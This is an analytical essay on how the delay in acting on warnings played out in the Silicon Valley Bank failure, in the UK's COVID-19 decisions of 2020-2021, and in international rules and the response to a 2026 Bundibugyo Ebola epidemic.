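Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets quadrupled in four years, from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to over $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). By the end of 2022, over 94% of its deposits were uninsured because they were above the $250,000 insurance limit.

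The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rise, older bonds lose value because new ones pay more. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% loses about 20% of its value if the market rate rises to 4%. At the end of 2022, SVB had about $15 billion of such losses on bonds it intended to keep until they matured, almost as much as its capital of $15.5 billion. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so it still looked well capitalised and set off none of the capital triggers.

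The Fed and California's bank regulator supervised SVB together. They had seen many of its problems:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how SVB managed its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash) |
| November 2021 | Considered a lower rating for governance, but postponed it |
| May 2022 | Found its board, risk management and internal audit ineffective |
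| August 2022 | Lowered its ratings and announced a formal agreement to fix the problems |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on its modelling of interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Warned senior Fed staff that liquidity was its greatest exposure in a recession |

On 14 February 2023, Fed staff also briefed the Board on rising interest rates, and the briefing referred specifically to SVB, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. When the bank failed three weeks later, the agreement announced in August was still a draft.

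### Why supervisors did not escalate

The Federal Reserve's own review partly blames a change in policy. Congress had relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and Fed leaders then put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks. Staff told the reviewers they felt they needed more evidence than before to justify criticism. In November 2021 the new team for large banks had grounds to lower SVB's rating, but colleagues had judged the bank satisfactory only six months earlier, so officials spent nine months collecting more evidence first. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls this approach "too deliberative".

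SVB's profits made it easier for supervisors to wait. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they treated the bank's strong earnings, and the fact that nothing had yet gone wrong, as offsetting the weaknesses they had found. IMF staff had reasoned in much the same way before 2007.

Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that examiners issued many findings without ranking them or aiming them at the risks that mattered, and failed to enforce liquidity rules that they knew SVB was breaking. The 31 findings still open when SVB failed partly support this. About half dealt with computer systems, data security or outside suppliers, six with liquidity and only one with interest-rate risk, although examiners had noticed weaknesses in that area in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

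Both explanations are probably right. A supervisor who needs more proof will act more slowly, and one with 31 open findings may not see which of them could cause the bank to fail. No rule required supervisors to act when uninsured deposits and unrealised losses both became very large, though both figures were available.

### The run of 9 March 2023

On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise over $2 billion of new capital. Investors urged the start-ups they had funded to withdraw their money. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, within about eight hours, according to the state regulator (California DFPI, 2023). That is about $5.3 billion an hour. SVB's former chief executive put the time at ten hours, or $4.2 billion an hour, in testimony reported by Fortune (2023).

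By either measure, SVB's customers asked to withdraw as much in about four hours as Washington Mutual's customers had withdrawn in ten days in 2008. *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* (2023) notes that regulators in 2008 considered losing 2% of deposits in a day a stress scenario. SVB received requests for more than twelve times that share. Its managers expected another $100 billion of withdrawals on 10 March, which would have brought the two-day total to 86% of deposits.

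SVB tried to borrow against its assets but had not prepared for such a large loan. Around midday it asked for about $20 billion from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which lends to banks against mortgages and other collateral. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* reports that the request came too late in the day to process. SVB then tried to move the collateral to the Fed but could not do that in time either. It ended the day with a cash balance of minus $958 million, and the state regulator closed it the next morning.

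The regulator blamed social media and mobile banking for the speed. Payments data suggest that the type of depositor mattered at least as much. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used records of transfers between banks to identify runs on 22 banks that March, only two of which failed. A relatively small number of large depositors drove the runs. A bank with thousands of insured households as depositors would have been much safer, even if it offered mobile banking.

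On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, and the Fed offered banks loans against bonds at full face value. Liberty Street Economics (2024), a New York Fed blog, shows that the exceptional outflows at other banks lasted only two business days and had stopped by 14 March. The response was fast and effective, but officials improvised it over a weekend. Large depositors got protection that neither they nor their banks had paid for, and they may expect it next time.

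No supervisor can investigate, decide and act within eight hours. In a run this fast, the useful decisions are the ones made months earlier, such as limiting uninsured deposits or requiring a bank to place collateral with the Fed in advance. Downgrading SVB in November 2021 would have left 16 months to take such steps, though Hewlett's agency doubts that any single one would have guaranteed the bank's survival.

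### US and Basel rules in late 2026

The Basel Committee has kept the permanent buffer voluntary. Under the timetable it published in 2024, Poland was due to reach 2%, Spain 1% and Greece 0.5% by October 2026. The United States has had the power to impose a countercyclical buffer since 2016 but has never set it above zero.

American regulators proposed stricter capital rules four months after SVB failed. Banks with at least $100 billion of assets would have had to count losses on bonds available for sale, but not on bonds they were holding to maturity, which made up the larger share of SVB's bonds. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and regulators never adopted that version.

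Supervision has since moved in the direction the House testimony favoured. In November 2025 the Fed published instructions telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. This could have helped with SVB, where computer systems took up so much of the examiners' attention. But in the same month the Fed weakened one of the few automatic consequences of a poor rating. Until then, a large bank rated deficient in any of three areas lost its "well managed" status, which limited its expansion, and supervisors would normally take enforcement action. Now a bank can keep that status with one deficient rating, and enforcement is no longer presumed. When supervisors finally downgraded SVB's parent company in August 2022, they rated it deficient only in governance, so it would still have counted as well managed under the new rule.

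## COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, with the cost of delay and the places that acted early

The British government had less time to act on COVID-19 than the sixteen months American supervisors had to act on what they knew about Silicon Valley Bank. The national lockdown of 23 March 2020 came twelve weeks after the first public report of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. By then, cases were doubling about every three days.

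### From the first reports to the WHO's declaration

Nobody knows exactly when the virus first infected a person, but a lawyer at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) said that genetic evidence pointed to between mid-October and mid-December 2019, and that the first reported case dated from 12 December. On 31 December Wuhan's health authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases, and WHO staff noticed the announcement the same day. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, which let laboratories elsewhere design tests. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January, but Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

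Chinese authorities sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, and its members disagreed over whether to recommend declaring a public health emergency of international concern, the WHO's formal alarm. Laboratories had confirmed 581 cases worldwide, and several members thought it was too early. A week later the count had risen to 7,818, partly because Chinese laboratories were catching up on untested patients. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency on 30 January, when countries outside China had reported 98 cases and no deaths.

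The WHO declared an international emergency 30 days after the first public report of the outbreak, much faster than in 2014, when it took 20 weeks from the laboratory identification of Ebola in Guinea. But in February most governments in Europe and the Americas did little beyond screening travellers and tracing the contacts of known cases. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO later called February 2020 a lost month for the world. Many governments acted only after 11 March, when the WHO's director-general described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the 2005 International Health Regulations. By then countries had reported about 118,000 cases.

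### How scarce testing hid the epidemic in Britain

British scientists had a reliable test in January, but laboratories could not process many samples. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) puts national capacity at 1,500 tests a day on 11 March and just over 6,000 on 20 March. Officials used most of the tests on hospital patients and on travellers from places with known outbreaks, so they missed many people who had caught the virus in Britain or brought it back from Spain and France. On 12 March the UK had about 600 confirmed cases, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people had the virus. The government stopped most testing outside hospitals that day. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news report on the inquiry's November 2026 findings about testing, attributes the halt to a lack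 of coordinated laboratory capacity and says it left policymakers with little data on how the virus was spreading.

The shortage was foreseeable, because a 2016 rehearsal for an outbreak of MERS, a related but less infectious virus, had shown that Britain would need to expand testing. Officials made no plan to do so. Ben Dyson, for the health department, accepted at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the need to expand testing was one of the exercise's lessons, but said nobody involved had imagined testing on the scale that COVID-19 required. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, agreed in evidence to the inquiry that testing and contact tracing had "no capacity for expansion to industrial scale".

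Wood and colleagues point out that a survey of randomly chosen people to find out how far the virus had spread would have needed only a fraction of the testing capacity available in March, especially if laboratories had tested samples in batches. The first such survey started on 25 April, almost three months after the first British cases. A survey would not have helped much in February, because if one person in 10,000 has a virus, a random sample of 5,000 will probably contain no cases. If one person in 200 has it, the same sample should contain about 25. A survey could therefore have shown the size of the epidemic in the second half of March, when ministers were deciding how strict their measures should be.

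### The inquiry's "lost month"

The British government set up the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2022 under Heather Hallett, a former judge. Her report on political decisions, published on 20 November 2025, describes the response of the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as "too little, too late".

In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett argues that the warning signs were clear once scientific advisers knew that the virus had left China and that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) reports that SAGE, which gives the government scientific advice in emergencies, had met as early as 22 January. All four UK governments knew that the virus could infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case, and they were learning that the country's system for testing and contact tracing was inadequate. But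 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, according to The Doctor, a magazine for British doctors. The Cabinet did not meet during the mid-February school holiday, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

The inquiry gives false confidence as one reason. The health department had assured ministers that Britain was well prepared, and many people outside government thought so too. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked Britain second, behind the United States.

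Britain had confirmed only about two dozen cases by the end of February, and a lockdown then would have looked absurd to most voters. But ministers could have prepared measures before deciding whether to use them, as Neustadt and Fineberg thought American officials should have done with the swine flu vaccine. Buying laboratory equipment and drafting lockdown rules would have cost little. Hallett found that none of the four governments had planned for a lockdown or worked out how to end one.

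### What changed between 13 and 23 March

Until mid-March the government planned to slow the epidemic with a few well-timed measures, so that hospitals could cope with its peak. The BBC reports that Vallance later told the inquiry scientists had been wrong to think they could control the virus so precisely. According to another BBC report on the inquiry's findings, containment had failed by 12 March, but experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

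| Date in March 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | Government asks people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days |
| 13 | Advisers realise that there are several times more cases than they had estimated |
| 16 | Ministers advise everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and whole households to isolate if one member has symptoms |
| 18 | Ministers announce that schools will close |
| 20 | Ministers order pubs, restaurants and gyms to close |
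| 23 | Johnson orders people to stay at home |

The new estimate of cases showed that the existing plan could overwhelm hospitals. The estimate changed because of better data, not a sudden surge. At the same time, the advisers shortened their estimate of the doubling time, but the virus had already been spreading at the faster rate for weeks.

The inquiry rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong. Hallett argues that governments had no choice by 23 March, but only because they had acted so late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that a lockdown was unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one. The inquiry also suggests that if ministers had issued the advice of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. This is much harder to establish than the claim that delay caused deaths, because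 no one knows how closely people would have followed voluntary advice when few were dying.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's best-known number comes from a model by researchers at Imperial College London. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, divided the population of each English region by age and stage of infection, with separate groups for care homes and hospital patients. They adjusted the model to match recorded deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibody surveys. The rate at which people infected one another could change direction only on certain dates, mostly those of policy changes. They then reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier or a week later.

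| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The inquiry's figure of 23,000 fewer deaths is the difference between the first two rows. Given the range, the reduction could be from about 10,000 to 33,000. Knock and colleagues also warned that unless the government brought forward its autumn restrictions too, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune.

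*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler model and gave a higher figure. It estimated that introducing both the voluntary and the compulsory measures a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer confirmed cases in England by 1 June, consistent with cases doubling about every three and a half days. It also estimated 34,000 fewer deaths and found that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

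In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, criticised the inquiry's use of the Imperial model. The inquiry had written in its report's executive summary that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths by 48%. The regulator found that this wording overstated the certainty of the result. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, also told the regulator that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. The regulator did not dispute the inquiry's conclusions about timing.

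In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definite and promised stricter checks on statistics in later summaries. He noted that the main report was worded more cautiously and that Hallett had relied on the consensus of all the evidence, not on one model. He added that the published paper had not made clear that it also moved the voluntary measures, but maintained that this did not change the position.

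If the model introduced every measure a week earlier, the estimate of 23,000 deaths prevented is for the whole package, and it doesn't show how many an earlier stay-at-home order would have prevented by itself. The estimate is still good evidence that Britain acted too late, but it is weaker evidence for a lockdown in particular than the executive summary implied.

### Were infections already falling?

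Wood and colleagues go further and dispute that the lockdown turned the epidemic around. They start from the fact that deaths lag well behind infections. In the data they use, the typical fatal infection takes about 23 days to kill, with wide variation. If I(t) is the number of people who catch a fatal infection on day t, and π(d) is the probability that such an infection takes d days to kill, then the expected number of deaths on day t is

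D(t) = Σ I(t − d) × π(d),

adding over all possible delays d. Wood and colleagues worked backwards from the recorded deaths to the smooth curve of infections that best explains them. For England, the curve peaks before 23 March. A separate study supports this, having asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had started.

They also explain why the Imperial model found infections rising until the eve of lockdown. Its infection rate could bend only at a dozen chosen dates, so it could not follow a rapid fall and partial recovery. When Wood and a colleague rebuilt the model with a more flexible curve and changed some of its other assumptions, the new version showed infections peaking before the lockdown.

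Applied to ten European countries, the method showed infections starting to fall at the start of a full lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the other cases, infections started falling before a full lockdown or without one. Governments tend to impose a lockdown as a last resort while reported cases are still rising, so reported cases will nearly always peak after it, whether or not the lockdown caused the fall.

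This is a strong argument against the claim that only a stay-at-home order could have stopped the first wave, but it does not show that Britain needed no restrictions. By 23 March, ministers had told people to avoid contact and had closed schools and pubs, and much of the public had changed its behaviour before being told to. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster. Knock and colleagues estimated that in mid-April each infected person infected 0.68 others on average. If one round of infection takes six days, daily infections halve in about 11 days at that rate. At 0.95, halving would take about 80 days, and hospitals would stay full for months.

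Ministers could not have seen the peak in infections when it happened, because the deaths that reveal it came weeks later. If the measures of 16 March caused most of the fall in infections, the case for acting a week earlier is stronger, since milder measures would have saved many of the same lives.

Wood and colleagues cite Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home, as a test of the models. Imperial's modellers had predicted about 35,000 deaths there in the first wave with social distancing but no lockdown, and fewer than 6,000 people died. But Sweden's death rate by July 2020 was about five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's, so Sweden's experience does not show that milder or later restrictions were harmless.

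### One and two weeks in the United States

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University asked the same question about the United States in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, published in late 2020. They used reported infections and deaths, along with data on movement between counties, to estimate how fast the virus spread in each county from 15 March to 3 May. They then simulated what would have happened if the same fall in transmission had started sooner.

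Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented* reports the published estimate that starting social distancing two weeks earlier would have prevented over a million US cases and 59,000 deaths by 3 May 2020, close to nine-tenths of the deaths reported by then. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), an earlier draft estimated that starting one week earlier would have prevented 62% of reported infections and 55% of reported deaths, with a range of 46% to 62% for deaths.

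These figures depend on the assumption that Americans would have reduced their contacts just as sharply two weeks earlier. Much of the reduction was voluntary, in response to news of full hospitals in New York. With fewer deaths in the news, fewer people might have stayed at home. NCRC's review of the draft, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, adds that the model treated all restrictions as one, so it could not show which worked, and that its results apply mainly to large cities. The estimates are therefore best read as the most that earlier action could have achieved.

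### The same delay in autumn 2020

Bad data can explain much of what went wrong in Britain in March 2020, but not what happened that September. By then, British laboratories could process over 200,000 tests a day, and the national statistics office was regularly testing random samples of the population. Cases were doubling about once a week instead of every three days, so ministers also had more time to decide.

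On 21 September, Vallance and Whitty warned publicly that if the trend continued, the UK would have 50,000 cases a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. The same day, SAGE advised ministers to consider a short lockdown, which became known as a circuit breaker. Johnson rejected the advice and relied first on the "rule of six", which limited the size of social gatherings, and from 14 October on a system of local tiers. SAGE had warned that the rule of six was unlikely to work, according to a summary of the inquiry's findings in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

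Reported cases in mid-October were less than half the number Vallance and Whitty had warned of, and critics accused them of scaremongering. But deaths reached about 400 a day in mid-November, twice the number they had warned of. Knock and colleagues estimated that the rule of six and the tiers slowed the spread of the virus but did not make infections fall. England entered a second lockdown on 5 November, more than six weeks after SAGE's advice.

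Hallett calls the repeated delay "inexcusable" and thinks a "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the second lockdown or possibly prevented it. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports her finding that Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions until the virus was out of control. Detection was much better by then, so nearly all of the delay came from the government's slowness to decide.

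The other governments in the UK provide a rough comparison. Advisers in Wales recommended further restrictions on 5 October, and ministers imposed a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Northern Ireland's divided government chose four weeks of restrictions when its advisers wanted six. It later let restrictions lapse for a week, and cases rose by about a quarter. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, which the inquiry credits with slowing the epidemic and avoiding a national lockdown that autumn. The four nations also differed in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

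*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, found that earlier lockdowns would have substantially reduced hospital admissions in most cases. However, moving the second lockdown by a week had no clear effect in the model, and people had already been reducing their contacts before it began.

The Alpha variant, which spread more easily than earlier variants, emerged in Kent in late 2020. The inquiry considers such a variant entirely foreseeable, but the four governments kept planning to relax restrictions for Christmas while cases rose. They changed course only when infections had reached critical levels, and in January 2021 they closed schools and ordered people to stay at home again.

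### Delta and Omicron in 2021

The government planned its exit from the third lockdown more carefully. In February 2021 it published a four-step timetable for England, with at least five weeks between steps. Before each step, ministers had to check four conditions: the vaccination programme was on course, vaccines were preventing serious illness, infections did not threaten to overwhelm hospitals, and no new variant had changed the risks. The conditions had no numerical thresholds, so ministers still had to use judgement, but the default was to wait if a condition failed.

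The Delta variant spread that spring, and in June Johnson postponed the last step of the plan from 21 June to 19 July so that more people could have a second vaccine dose. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites this kind of delay as evidence that all four governments had learned from earlier lockdowns. Waiting was also more attractive than in March 2020, when it had provided only more information, because each week of delay now allowed millions of people to gain protection from vaccines.

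Omicron, which arrived in late 2021, shows why it is hard to judge a decision by its outcome. On 19 December, government modellers advised that early restrictions might be necessary to protect hospitals. Ministers decided against another lockdown, and far fewer patients needed hospital beds than the most prominent projections had suggested. Wood and colleagues treat this as a failed forecast that could have led to costly and unnecessary restrictions. The inquiry in effect says that ministers were lucky. Over 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, and the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Both views can be right, because a government should prepare for a bad outcome even when the odds are good.

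### Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand

Some places kept deaths very low in 2020. The table compares three of them with the UK using reported deaths, which are an undercount everywhere.

| Place | In place before 2020 | Created during the outbreak | COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Law providing for a central epidemic command, quarantine powers | Link between health insurance and travel records, mask rationing | 0.3 |
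| South Korea | Fast approval of new tests, powers to trace contacts through phone and card records | Drive-through testing, centres for mild cases | 18 |
| New Zealand | Emergency and quarantine laws, influenza plan | Four alert levels, policy of elimination | 5 |
| United Kingdom | Public health laws, influenza plan | Mass testing, lockdown rules | 1,100 |

Taiwan had reformed its system after SARS. On 31 December 2019, the day of Wuhan's announcement, officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. They activated the epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. A week later, doctors could see from a patient's insurance record whether the patient had recently been to Wuhan. The government tracked quarantined people by phone and paid them. In Britain, the inquiry later found that people who had to isolate received too little financial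 and practical help, according to Hits Radio.

South Korea prepared after a 2015 outbreak of MERS infected 186 people and killed 38. Hospitals had been short of tests, so the government created a procedure for approving new ones in an emergency. The British exercise had identified the same weakness, but Britain had not acted on it. In December 2019 South Korean health officials rehearsed a response to an unknown coronavirus. They met test manufacturers on 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, and approved the first commercial test eight days later. When a large outbreak began at a church in Daegu in mid-February, laboratories could soon test over 10,000 people a day, several times Britain's capacity in mid-March. Daily cases fell from about 900 at the end of February to about 100 in mid-March without a national stay-at-home order.

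New Zealand, by contrast, had prepared mainly for influenza and improvised most of what worked. It announced its four alert levels on 21 March 2020, three weeks after its first case, and reached the highest level four days later, with about 200 cases and no deaths. A court later ruled that the hastily issued stay-at-home order had been justified but unlawful for its first nine days. The alert levels helped the government react quickly in August 2021, when it locked down the whole country on the day it found a single case, which it suspected was Delta.

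Geography helped all three. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. New Zealand is also remote and sparsely populated. Its first case came a month after Britain's, which gave its government time to learn from Italy's disaster. But Taiwan is close to mainland China and had heavy traffic with it, so it was among the places most at risk in January. Britain is mostly an island too, but it left its borders open, and travellers brought in the virus more than a thousand separate times, mainly from Spain, France and Italy.

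Three successes are not enough to prove that any particular law or plan caused them. Recent experience of a dangerous epidemic may have mattered as much, since it made officials and the public readier to act on a few cases. Early success also had drawbacks. South Korean authorities published such detailed accounts of patients' movements that neighbours could sometimes identify them. New Zealand made many of its citizens abroad wait for places in quarantine hotels. Taiwan, with almost no virus, was slow to vaccinate, and when the Alpha variant began spreading there in May 2021, several hundred people died within three months.

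### The costs of restrictions

Hallett writes that lockdowns saved lives but "left lasting scars on society". They delayed the diagnosis of other diseases, harmed mental health, disrupted children's schooling and widened inequality.

Wood and colleagues estimate the cost of the UK's restrictions per year of life they might have saved. Early modelling suggested that about half a million people in the UK could die with little intervention. Subtracting recorded deaths leaves about 300,000 lives that restrictions might have saved, or three million years of life at ten years each. They put extra borrowing and lost economic activity at £1 trillion or more, which is at least £330,000 per year of life. Britain's health service normally pays no more than about £30,000 per year of life for a new drug. They also argue that economic damage shortens lives among the poor, as it seems to have done after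 the 2008 financial crisis.

The calculation attributes the whole economic loss to government restrictions, but some of it would have happened anyway. The American economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared nearby businesses under different local rules in spring 2020. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions explained only seven of those points, because most people were staying away by choice. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harm would have occurred under any response. Their stronger criticism is that the government put far more effort into modelling the virus than into estimating the harm its own measures caused.

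The harm lockdowns do is also a reason to start them early. In the Imperial model, starting the first lockdown a week sooner would have saved about 23,000 lives by July, while extending it by two weeks would have saved about 8,300 by December. An extra week at the beginning would therefore have saved more than five times as many lives as an extra week at the end, although children would have missed just as much school in either. And if the simpler English model is right that acting a week earlier would have halved the time in lockdown, the delay increased the damage from restrictions as well as the number of deaths.

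### The government's response in March 2026

The UK Government (2026) replied to Hallett's 19 recommendations on 25 March 2026 and broadly agreed with them. Its crisis handbook, revised in 2025, now recommends two Cabinet committees for a long emergency, one for strategy and one for operations, with a taskforce to bring together advice and data. Officials have drafted a plan for how ministers would make decisions in a pandemic and tested parts of it in a national exercise in autumn 2025.

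The government promised to review how well restrictions worked and what side effects they had, and to develop options that ministers could use next time. It also agreed to review the law on civil emergencies by March 2027. But it refused to make assessing how decisions affect children a legal requirement, arguing that this could become a box-ticking exercise.

These changes could shorten the time ministers take to decide on a response, because they would not have to design committees in the middle of an epidemic, as they did in 2020. The arrangements specify who would meet and who would advise them, but set no level of infections or hospital admissions at which ministers must act. In September 2020 ministers already had good data and clear advice, and still waited more than six weeks.

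## Epidemic rules since 2022 and the Ebola epidemic of 2026

Britain rewrote its plans after COVID-19, and in 2022 the WHO's members began negotiating changes to the International Health Regulations and a separate pandemic treaty. They agreed on the changes in June 2024 and on most of the treaty in May 2025. A year later, an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) showed how quickly governments and the WHO now react.

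### A level of alarm above the PHEIC

The amended regulations took effect in September 2025, though not in the United States, which had rejected them. They keep the PHEIC, the WHO's formal emergency declaration, and add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one when a communicable disease has spread widely in several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and seriously disrupted their societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid international action involving whole governments.

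The words "high risk" allow a declaration before the worst has happened, but the definition sets no numerical threshold, so the decision still depends on judgement. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Stocking's panel asked for a level of alarm below the PHEIC. Negotiators later considered such a level, called an "early action alert", but dropped it.

Each country must now name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. Countries also promise to help one another pay for surveillance and obtain medical products, as far as their laws and resources allow. A new committee of member states reviews progress but cannot impose penalties. Governments must still report a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it.

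### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Those countries would have to plan how to prevent and detect outbreaks, including in animals, strengthen their health systems, and support drug and vaccine production in more regions. Many of these duties carry qualifications such as "as appropriate". The agreement explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

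Its most specific commitment is that, in a pandemic emergency, manufacturers that join a new sharing system would offer the WHO 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them, at least half of that as a donation. Declaring a pandemic emergency would then trigger a specific response.

The system does not exist yet because countries have not agreed on the annex meant to contain its rules, and nobody can sign the Pandemic Agreement until they do. The annex would cover the rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and access to the products that companies develop from them. Countries missed their first deadline of May 2026. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now aim to finish by May 2027.

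The dispute is largely about who has to commit first. Because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, many developing countries want binding contracts before they hand over samples and sequences. A country loses its bargaining power once it has published a sequence, so a promise to settle the benefits later is worth little. Countries with large drug industries worry that contracts and tracking who uses the data would slow research and discourage companies from joining.

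### Three months without a diagnosis

The 2026 epidemic is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that caused the 2014 epidemic. Scientists identified it in 2007, and it had caused only two known outbreaks before this one. In August 2026 the WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, said genetic sequencing dated the start of the epidemic to February (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

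A CDC model gave a similar date. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) estimated that the virus passed from an animal to a person around 19 February if it had killed 50 people by 24 May, and around 29 January if it had killed 200.

The first known patient, a health worker in the city of Bunia, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area, where four health workers had died within four days. According to LabMedica, a trade publication, about 50 deaths had already been reported there.

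The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples for Ebola on its standard equipment, and all were negative because that test detects only the more common Ebola virus. Scientists in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away, then found Bundibugyo virus in eight of 13 samples. The WHO (2026) describes a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gives are about 20 days apart. Confirmation came about twelve weeks after the probable start of the outbreak, a delay as long as in Guinea in 2014.

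### One day to declare an emergency

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | First known patient falls ill | None confirmed |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert | About 50 deaths, none confirmed as Ebola |
| 15 May | DRC announces laboratory confirmation | 8 confirmed, 246 suspected |
| 16 May | WHO decides to declare a PHEIC | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |
| 28 May | United States promises $112 million, EU €15 million | 134 confirmed, 906 suspected |
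| 5 June | Health agencies launch a $518 million response plan | 534 confirmed |
| 17 November | Emergency Committee meets for the third time | 11,613 confirmed, including 5,678 deaths |

The figures from 16 May to 5 June include Uganda, and the last is for the DRC alone.

Tedros declared the emergency without waiting for the Emergency Committee, which met three days later and agreed with him. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he judged that the outbreak did not amount to a pandemic emergency. In 2014, the declaration came 20 weeks after a laboratory identified the virus.

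If the epidemic grew from one infection on 19 February to 246 suspected cases on 15 May, it doubled almost eight times, or about once every 11 days. This estimate is rough because some suspected patients had other diseases and many real cases went unreported. At that rate, the epidemic almost quadrupled between the first known patient's symptoms and the announcement of 15 May, and almost doubled between the alert and the announcement. It grew by only about 7% in the one day between the announcement and the WHO's decision.

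Funding took longer. Britain promised up to £20 million on 21 May, but the larger American pledge came twelve days after the declaration, and pledges take time to provide staff and beds. Confirmed cases then quadrupled in about a week, partly because laboratories had begun testing more people.

### Uganda's twenty cases

Uganda confirmed its first case on the same day as the DRC, four days after the patient was admitted to a private hospital in Kampala. He was an elderly man from the DRC who entered the hospital on 11 May and died three days later. Developments Today, a news site, credits the detection to Uganda's monitoring of deaths, its links with private hospitals, and a national laboratory that could identify the virus.

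Health workers in Uganda then had few patients and could follow nearly everyone those patients had met. By late May they had listed 436 contacts for nine cases, or about 48 per case. Health workers in the DRC had listed 2,635 contacts for 125 confirmed and 906 suspected cases, or fewer than three per case, according to a WHO update (2026). Uganda ended with 20 cases and two deaths. Its outbreak was officially over on 27 August, according to the *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised Uganda's rapid control and expressed "grave concern" about the DRC.

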